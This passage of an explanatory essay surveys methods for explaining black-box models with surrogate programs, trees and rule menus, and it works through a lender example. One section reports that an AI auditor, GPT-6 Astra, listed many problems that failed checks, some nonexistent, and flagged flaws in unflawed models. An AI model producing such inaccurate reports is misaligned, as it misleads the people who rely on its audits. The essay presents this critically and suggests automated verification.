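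Random edits can produce loops, as the Karel programs show, but they are unlikely to produce a sensible call to a library that parses English sentences, and they don't produce meaningful names such as `enough_documents`. A language model can write all of these in ordinary Python. One drawback is that the number of nodes becomes an even worse measure of size. `is_prime(n)` has two nodes, but anyone who wants to check it may have to read or trust a lot of code behind the name.

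In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), GPT-5 received 100 examples of 100-digit numbers, each labelled as prime or not. It first tried simple rules about digits, then remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for checking whether a number is prime. Random edits to a program would almost certainly never have produced this algorithm.

GPT-5 had presumably seen the algorithm in training, which helps if the black box tests for primes but could mislead if it is a neural network that has learned only a rough rule about digits. Scoring will reveal the difference if the recorded inputs include numbers on which the rough rule and the real test disagree. When two programs tie on every recorded input, the choice depends on the language model's tendencies, which probably favour the more familiar program. For example, a rule that rewards everyone's savings is more familiar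 than one that ignores young people's savings.

### Programs for attention heads

The largest study of this kind, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026), explains parts of language models themselves. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contain many components called attention heads. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw information from. Hayes, Li and Andreas looked for Python programs that reproduce these weights from the sentence alone.

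The researchers recorded the attention weights of every head in four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. For each head, they put the largest 2.5% of the weights into a prompt and asked another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a program. They ran the program, picked out the sentences on which it did best and worst, and asked for one revision. From fewer than 4,000 candidates, they obtained 1,664 programs, one for each head. This cost about $150, or nine cents per program.

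The score is the overlap between the real weights *A* and the program's weights *Â*, also known as intersection over union:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose an attention head puts 0.7 of a token's weight on the first token and 0.3 on the previous one, while the program puts all of it on the first. Adding up the smaller of the two weights at each position gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3. The overlap is therefore 0.7/1.3, or 54%, although the program puts 70% of the weight in the right place. An overlap of 79% means that about 88% of the weight is in the right place.

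| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 704 | 672 |
| Mean overlap, best program for each head | 69% | 74% | 79% |
| The same, according to the appendix | 61% | 67% | not given |
| Mean overlap, program written for that head | 46% | 28% | not given |
| Heads that another head's program fits better | 95.8% | 99.9% | not given |

The paper does not explain why the two sets of means differ. The gains it reports from switching to the best program, 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama, match the lower set. The fourth model, BERT, did worse than the other three. Its heads can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and Hayes and colleagues think this makes the heads' patterns harder to capture.

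Surprisingly, only one of TinyLlama's 704 heads kept the program written for it (last row of the table). So the language model was not very good at writing a program to match a particular head's pattern, and much of the success came from scoring every program on every head. This scoring takes little compute, and other explainers could copy it. It also helps that many heads are simple. Programs that give most of the weight to the first token match a large share of GPT-2's heads well.

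A program can match a head's weights and still miss details that affect the model's predictions. To test this, Hayes and colleagues replaced the weights with the program's while the model was running, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. They report average increases as low as 16% with a quarter of the heads replaced. Programs of a deliberately wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time the first 5–10% of heads had been replaced.

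Deleting the heads is a tougher comparison, because if a model hardly uses a head, any program that does little harm will seem to explain it. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two showed no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

The results on six multiple-choice benchmarks are weaker evidence. Hayes and colleagues report that programs could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same scores until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. So for GPT-2, the scores would have been much the same without the programs. Each score also comes from only 200 questions, so its standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points.

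The method needs the attention weights inside the model, so it is not a black-box explanation in the strict sense. The programs reproduce only where an attention head draws information from, and the network still computes what the head passes on. The study is good evidence that a language model can write short code that fits a complicated target, but none of its programs predicts what GPT-2 will write next.

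### Wrong answers as edits to a correct program

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied people as well as other black boxes, using only their answers. They used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They asked which rule would lead someone to a particular wrong answer.

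The researchers started from a program that solves the puzzle, written in a language of 160 functions for handling grids. A language model received this program and the wrong answer, and proposed changes to at most two, four or eight lines, with five attempts at each limit. The researchers applied the changes, deleted any lines that no longer had an effect, and ran the result. They kept a program only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids.

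In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That program works for the first two examples and fails on the third.

After the researchers removed near misses and copied grids, the method reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. It reproduced between 51.5% and 62.8% of wrong attempts by two language models, one of which was run at three levels of reasoning effort. The method probably misses mistakes that make the rule more complicated, because its edits replace lines and never add any.

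LeGris and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search on the puzzles with handwritten solutions. It generated 16.7 million programs, each one edit away from a solution, and took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores. These programs reproduced 25.8% of people's wrong attempts, compared with 52.5% for the language model on the same puzzles. The language model reproduced more because it could change several lines at once, but it missed about 11% of the one-edit programs that the exhaustive search had matched to people's answers.

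The programs for wrong answers were on average 19.1% shorter than the solutions. Part of this difference arises because deleting unused lines can only shorten a program. As a control, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. The remaining 13.9 percentage points are evidence that people's mistaken rules tend to be simpler than the correct ones. The language models showed the same tendency, and the one with adjustable reasoning effort showed it more strongly when it reasoned less.

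The method's main weakness is that each program has to match only one answer. A whole grid is much harder to match by chance than a yes-or-no answer, but several rules can still produce the same grid, and the median number of programs found per wrong answer was two. To see how often this matters, LeGris and colleagues planted 148 errors by editing solutions themselves. With up to three edits allowed, the method found a matching program for all but one of the errors, but it found the planted program only about two-thirds of the time.

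This is the same problem as explaining the lender from Ana's approval alone. A stricter test would give the same solver a second grid on which the candidate programs disagree.

### Whether local search is obsolete

Genetic programming is a stronger baseline for language models than exhaustive search. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with PushGP, a genetic programming system, on 25 programming tasks. Each system had 100 attempts per task. An attempt succeeded if the program was right on every example, up to 200 from training and 2,000 new ones, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

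| Successes out of 100 | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel Case | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| Greatest common divisor | 14 | 95 | 100 |
| Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 99 |
| Snow Day | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks solved, out of 25 | 17 | 15 | 18 |

Having a description of the rule makes a very large difference on Fuel Cost and Middle Character. But someone explaining a black box has no such description, because the rule is what they are trying to find. The relevant comparison therefore uses examples alone, and there PushGP solved two more tasks. That lead is fragile, because four of its 17 tasks were each solved only once in 100 runs.

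The comparison also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because each attempt was a single answer with no feedback, while a PushGP run could try up to 1.2 million candidates. A language model might do much better inside the usual loop of scoring and revision, and the version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024. However, Hernandez and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o partly retrieves programs from its training data, which would help less with a black box whose rule nobody has written down.

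The two methods succeed on different tasks, which is the better reason to keep local search. Together they solved 22 of the 25 tasks from examples alone, and 23 when GPT-4o also had the descriptions.

A language model can also write a program and leave its numbers to a separate search, since language models, like random edits, are poor at choosing exact numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025), a small language model writes programs that control simulated robots. The system replaces every number in a program with a parameter, then tunes the parameters with a simple local search of 100 steps. It puts the best programs back into the prompt for the next round.

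With the same amount of time, tuning raised the reward on all five tasks. The gain was modest for swinging up a pendulum (from 533 to 591) and large for a realistic four-legged robot (from 33.8 to 152.5). These programs were meant to perform well rather than explain, but one could tune a surrogate's constants the same way by scoring fidelity instead of reward. Tuning would save many rounds of guessing for a black box with an age limit or an income threshold, although there would be nothing to tune around Ana.

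### Names that nobody scored

Bosio and colleagues print their best programs, all under 35 lines, and describe them as interpretable. Some of them are easy to misread. In the program for a running robot, the first eight numbers of the input are positions and the next nine are velocities. The program contains this line:

```
vel = obs[3:6]
```

It takes the fourth to sixth numbers, which are all positions. The program that catches a ball in a cup has a different fault:

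```
if abs(ball_pos[0] - cup_pos[0]) > -12.071:
```

An absolute value is never negative, so this test is always true. A third program has a branch that can never run, because its condition requires a quantity to be both at least 1.131 and below 0.825. The branch contains twelve numbers and a comment about a balanced stance.

Variable names and comments do not affect the reward. Renaming `vel` to `pos` would leave the score the same, so the search does not tend to correct a wrong name or comment. Hayes and colleagues, for example, sorted GPT-2's heads into types by grouping the programs' written descriptions, but their overlap scores test the code, not those descriptions.

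Wrong names are probably worse than meaningless ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) treats it as known that misleading names make people misread code confidently, and tests whether language models do the same. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code. Asking a second language model to tidy up an explanation may therefore not fix its names. It is safer to check each name against the data and to delete each test in turn to see whether any output changes.

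### Surrogates for tables and text

Several recent systems apply these methods to the kinds of classifier that the older families usually explain. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) build a rule set by repeatedly asking a coding model for the next rule. Their rule sets are competitive with those of the best rule learners on tabular data, especially when there are few examples, and much better on text. However, they measured accuracy on labelled examples, not fidelity to a black box.

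*J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from language models adapted to classify text, and it does report fidelity. Across six yes-or-no tasks, a single variable reproduced 76.7% of a classifier's decisions on average, and 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. These variables come from inside the classifier, so the rules, like the attention programs, need access that a black box does not allow.

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) is closer to the strict setting. It replaces one step of a language model's work with a Python function fitted to that step's recorded inputs and outputs. A coding model writes several candidates, and their failures are added to the next prompt. When the function returns no answer, the original model handles the case. The system keeps the code only if wrong answers are rare on held-out cases. The purpose is to save money, but the function resembles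 an anchor because it answers only where it is reliable. The method also has an option to learn only from recordings that led to a correct final result, which an explainer should avoid because it hides the model's mistakes.

Length is a recurring problem. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), a language model writes code that computes features, and a decision tree combines them. One of its chess models can use up to 50,000 lines of code.

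Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran into a milder version of this. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and it had to return a formula made of weighted features, slopes that start at a threshold, and products of two features, rather than an arbitrary program.

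The formulas had a mean R² of 0.976 against the models' outputs, compared with 0.959 for a formula fitted by an analyst. But they had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. The prompt allowed as many terms as needed, with no penalty for complexity, so some of the gain in fidelity may come from the extra length. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not read such a formula at a glance.

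GPT-6 Astra also wrote a list of problems for each model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. A script that Liu and Yang had written to detect these kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. The rest of GPT-6 Astra's lists were less reliable. Of 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of those were real but small or confined to some patients, and 15% of the total could not be found in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

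Readers can't tell these reports apart by how they sound. But each one is a claim about what the model does, so further queries can test it. Liu and Yang suggest having a program run these tests before anyone reads the list.

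## Choosing or combining families for a task

No family was best in every comparison. Weighted sums beat trees on some data and lost to them on other data, and people who predicted well from a tree often could not work out what to change. The summary "no fixed family suits every task" can mean three things, and each needs a different remedy.

No family fits every function. Linear rules cannot match the lender's model, and no readable tree can match parity on twenty features. The remedy is to use a richer family, or to fit several families and measure the fidelity of each. Asking readers which family they like does not solve this problem.

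Sometimes no family suits every reader. The program `guarantor if young else savings` describes the lender exactly, but it may mean little to someone who has never seen code. A more expressive family would not help that person, because fidelity is already perfect. The explainer has to present the program differently and test the new version on the people who will use it.

Sometimes no single family answers every question. A reader can easily predict a decision from the lender's four-leaf tree, but has to compare leaves on different branches to find out whether youth ever counts against someone. For that question, it is better to work out the answer and show it instead of the whole tree.

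Singh and colleagues base their 2016 argument on premises about functions and readers. They hardly discuss questions, though they do suggest using software-analysis tools to check a program for properties such as security and privacy.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model to the black box near one case. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. Since all eight use linear models, the result does not compare families of explanations.

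The theorem uses a distance between the black box *f* and a family *G*. In slightly simplified notation, with ℓ for the loss at a single input, it is

$$d(f,G) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_{x}\, \ell(f,g,x)$$

This is the worst error, over all inputs, of the family member whose worst error is smallest. Now take any surrogate from *G* that fits well in one neighbourhood of a case. The theorem states that the same case has another neighbourhood in which the surrogate's worst error is at least *d*. The proof is short:

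1. Find the input, however far away, where the surrogate's error is largest.
2. Build a neighbourhood that contains both the case and that input. Han and colleagues use the straight line between them. With yes-or-no features, the two points alone are enough.
3. The surrogate's worst error there is its worst error anywhere, and no member of *G* has a worst error below *d*.

In the lender example, each disagreement counts as an error of 1. Every linear rule is wrong about someone, so *d* is 1. The rule that is wrong only about Ben has no error in a neighbourhood of Ana that gives Ben no weight, and a worst error of 1 in any neighbourhood that includes him. Averaged over all eight kinds of applicant, though, the rule is still right 87.5% of the time.

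The theorem holds *G* fixed and varies the neighbourhood, so it does not rank families. It does not constrain *G* when *G* contains the black box, since *d* is then zero and one surrogate can be best everywhere. In the lender example, the family of four-node programs contains the black box but the family of three-node programs does not, and hardly any short program will equal a random forest. Enlarging a family never raises *d*, but this is a weak argument for richer families because *d* is only a lower limit. A flexible surrogate may fit the copies perfectly and still be badly wrong elsewhere.

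A surrogate needs a stated neighbourhood or an assumption about the black box. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines two such assumptions. If the black box could be any polynomial, its value and slope at one input place no restriction on the labels it gives to any finite set of other inputs. If its slope is bounded and changes smoothly, the value and slope at one input carry information about others.

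The results of testing explanations also depend on the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network for life expectancy, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. A method scored better the less the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and three others did best when the alteration set features to zero, and two gradient methods did best when it added random noise, so the choice of alteration largely determined which methods scored best.

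One recommendation is to prefer methods that exactly recover a black box belonging to the family. One can test program search the same way, by giving it a black box that is secretly a short program and checking whether it returns that program.

### One language for every reader

Singh and colleagues (2016) reject every existing family partly because different users and domains probably need different forms of explanation, but they then propose a single language for everyone. Their proposal does not follow if users need different forms.

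They reply that one can adjust a program's length to suit the reader. One could adjust its layout too, since programs can imitate trees, lists and weighted sums.

Changing the program's length helps little in the lender example. The best one-node program, `guarantor`, is right about six of the eight kinds of applicant. Programs with two or three nodes do no better, because they can mention at most two of the three facts, and the exact program needs four nodes. So a beginner who cannot follow a conditional gets an explanation that is wrong about the other two kinds. It is also still code, which people in the highway experiment rated harder to use than a tree with the same content.

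Adjusting the layout is more promising. A reader who prefers separate rules could have

```
(young and guarantor) or (not young and savings)
```

This is exact, but it has eight nodes, so the prototype would reject it. To return it, the search would need a complexity penalty that is lower for rules when the reader prefers rules. Someone would then have to decide which penalty suits which reader, which amounts to choosing a family. A translation into English requires the same decision, and the translation itself must also be checked.

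The reply is right only that programs are a good format for storing a surrogate, because one language can express a tree, a weighted sum or a mixture of the two, and one search can look for all of them. This does not mean that everyone should read the surrogate as a program.

### A menu of surrogates

Instead of fixing the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity in advance, an explainer can compute the whole menu. A surrogate is Pareto-optimal if no other member of the family is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For the lender, with all eight kinds of applicant counted equally, the menus are short:

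| Family | Pareto-optimal sizes and their fidelity |
|---|---|
| Linear | no weights, 50%; one weight, 75%; three weights, 87.5% |
| Tree | one leaf, 50%; two leaves, 75%; four leaves, 100% |
| Program | one node, 75%; four nodes, 100% |

The five-node program `guarantor and (young or savings)` is correct for seven of the eight kinds, but it is not on the menu because the four-node program is shorter and more faithful.

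Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, compute such menus for decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches may merge. They object to the usual method of minimizing a weighted sum of error and complexity because it can miss useful options. Suppose three surrogates have 1, 6 and 10 nodes and errors of 30%, 20% and 5%. The middle one beats the smallest only if the penalty per node is below 0.02, and beats the largest only if the penalty is above 0.0375. No penalty meets both conditions, so the method never selects the middle surrogate, although it is the best choice for someone who can manage at most six nodes.

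Their method encodes the search as a set of logical clauses. Some are compulsory, such as those that make the diagram well formed. Optional clauses earn points when the diagram agrees with the black box on a sample, leaves a node unused or includes a test that the user prefers. A standard solver finds the diagram with the most points. No diagram is both simpler and more accurate than this one, so the method next searches for diagrams that are simpler but less accurate, and for diagrams that are more accurate but less simple. It repeats this until nothing is left to search.

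One of their black boxes decides when the camera on an aircraft taxiing along a runway is reliable. The most accurate of three diagrams they print matches the black box on 94% of the samples and scores 0.71 for simplicity. Another matches it on 90% and scores 0.89. This second diagram counts the camera as reliable in the morning if the aircraft starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. Many people would accept the four-point drop in accuracy to get the simpler explanation.

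They also explained a neural network that predicts bank-loan decisions. With 365 samples, the method found seven Pareto-optimal diagrams, typically in about nine seconds each, though one took over six minutes. With 608 samples, it found only four. It also found fewer diagrams for the other two black boxes when given more samples, so some of the variety may have been noise.

Torfah and colleagues calculated the sample sizes to guarantee that the chosen diagram is nearly the best in its family, but they assumed that some diagram in the family matches the black box exactly. Someone choosing a family does not know whether that is true. Their formula without this assumption would require about 15,000 samples for the loan network instead of 365, and the logic puzzle grows with every sample.

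*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) makes the search faster by weakening the guarantee. A randomised tree search proposes decision trees until its time runs out. A logic solver then checks whether a slightly better tree exists for each proposal, and replaces the proposal if so. This check can miss much better trees: if it covers only accuracy gains of up to two points, for instance, it will miss an equally simple tree that is ten points more accurate. The paper reports menus close to the guaranteed ones on several benchmarks, and results on larger problems where the earlier method finds nothing.

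In both methods the user picks the family first. One could compute a menu for each family, as in the table, but comparing the menus requires a common unit of size, such as the time real readers need.

A menu can also leave out alternatives. Torfah and colleagues keep one diagram for each pair of scores, although two diagrams with equal scores may rely on different facts. Leo Breiman called the same situation in predictive models the Rashomon effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats it as an opportunity, because when many models perform about equally well, people can use other criteria to choose among them. For a surrogate, those criteria might include whether the reader can check the facts it relies on.

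### Fitting the form to the person

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) let a system choose the form of explanation while people worked. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven-block city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree, or a picture with the important regions highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants could recognize them because their explanations cited something irrelevant, such as the weather.

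In a first study, 30 people used each form for whole journeys. They preferred sentences to pictures and pictures to trees, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with pictures. Trees took the longest to read, but people using them were the least likely to make two mistakes in a row. People did not noticeably do best with the form they liked best.

The adaptive system therefore keeps two records for each person: which forms they have disliked, and which forms they have made mistakes with. From these it computes two sets of probabilities for choosing the next form, *d<sub>P</sub>* for preference and *d<sub>T</sub>* for performance, and mixes them:

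$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

A neural network predicts which way the person will turn. If it gives 80% to the correct turn, λ is 0.8 and the system mostly follows the person's taste. If it gives 80% to a wrong turn, λ is 0.2 and the system mostly picks whatever has prevented mistakes.

Another 60 people each tried this balanced system and one of four alternatives. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the balanced system than with randomly chosen forms (p = 0.03) or with forms chosen by preference alone (p = 0.02). The balanced system did not differ significantly from choosing by performance alone or from always using sentences. Silva and colleagues conclude that the balanced system is no worse than the best fixed form. If the groups were equal, each comparison had about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

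This is good evidence against choosing the form of explanation by people's tastes, but it does not show that personalising beats one well-chosen form. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so fidelity was not a factor. The system also had access to the correct turn at every junction and needed repeated feedback. A loan officer who handles hundreds of cases could provide some of that feedback, but an applicant who receives one letter cannot.

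### One surrogate, several views

A simpler arrangement is to keep one surrogate and derive each person's explanation from it. *ReasonX* does this with a decision tree. It turns each path into a set of linear conditions, which users can combine with their own. The same tree can then provide the rule behind a decision, the nearest case with a different outcome, or an answer about a whole group.

The cases can be incomplete. In one example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus a heater's contribution is between 0 and 100 degrees. Given only a room temperature of −10 degrees, the tool returns the heater settings that keep the water liquid, from 10 to 110 degrees.

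Deriving all the views from one surrogate prevents the contradictions that can arise between separately fitted surrogates, such as the linear ones for Ana and Ben. However, the views share every mistake in the surrogate, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. *ReasonX* therefore relies on the tree having high fidelity.

When no single readable surrogate is faithful enough, *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes blending several local surrogates, with weights that depend on the case and add up to 1. Trees with linear leaves are a special case where one local surrogate gets all the weight. When several surrogates share the weight, a reader has to work through all of them to understand one decision. The same review suggests adding readable summaries, such as a short rule set, when the surrogate has to be complex.

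### Three people and one lender

Suppose a loan officer, an applicant and an auditor all want to understand how the lender decides. If three yes-or-no facts describe each applicant, the explainer can query all eight kinds of applicant, find the program `guarantor if young else savings`, and store it as the surrogate for all three people.

**The loan officer** wants to know what the model will decide about the next applicant, and what to ask first. The four-leaf tree suits this because it starts with the first question and ends with the decision. It is also small enough to print on a card.

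Before the officer relies on the card, the explainer should compare it with the model's decisions on the applicants this officer sees, because fidelity depends on the mix of applicants. The linear rule that is wrong only about applicants like Ben has a fidelity of 60% if 40% of the officer's applicants are like him. If the card and the model agree on all 300 applicants in a random sample, the officer can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of such applicants. The officer should also try predicting a few decisions with the card hidden, since it will not always be available.

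**The applicant**, Cal, is young, has savings but no guarantor, and was refused. Cal wants to know what would change the decision, and one or two sentences can explain it: "The lender would approve you if you had a guarantor. It would also approve you without one once it no longer counts you as young, if you still have your savings."

A search that holds age fixed would miss the second option, and one that lets age change freely would produce advice for some older applicants to become younger. The search should therefore allow age only to increase. The linear rule above would also miss this option, because growing older would make Cal an applicant like Ben.

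The check takes two queries to the black box, one for each altered application. The letter also needs a date, because Cal may wait years and *ReasonX* points out that retraining a model can invalidate this kind of advice.

**The auditor** wants to know whether youth ever counts against an applicant. For this the explainer can lay out the surrogate as a decision table, with applicants who differ only in age side by side:

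| | Young | Not young |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor and savings | approve | approve |
| Guarantor only | approve | refuse |
| Savings only | refuse | approve |
| Neither | refuse | refuse |

Being young helps an applicant in the second row and hurts one in the third. A weighted sum fitted to all eight kinds of applicant gives youth a weight of zero, so an auditor who saw only that sum might clear the lender. To estimate how many people the rule affects, the auditor also needs to know how common each row is among real applicants.

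The auditor should use any surrogate only to find suspicious pairs, then query the black box on both members of each pair to settle whether the difference is real. Four pairs cover every case for this lender. With income and dozens of other features, sampled pairs can prove that age sometimes hurts, but proving that it never does would require an exact method and access to the model itself.

That larger model would probably also need more than one surrogate. The officer might get a rough tree for all applicants, and Cal might get a more exact rule for people like him. The two could disagree about his case, so the explainer should check for conflicts before sending the letter and resolve them by querying the black box.
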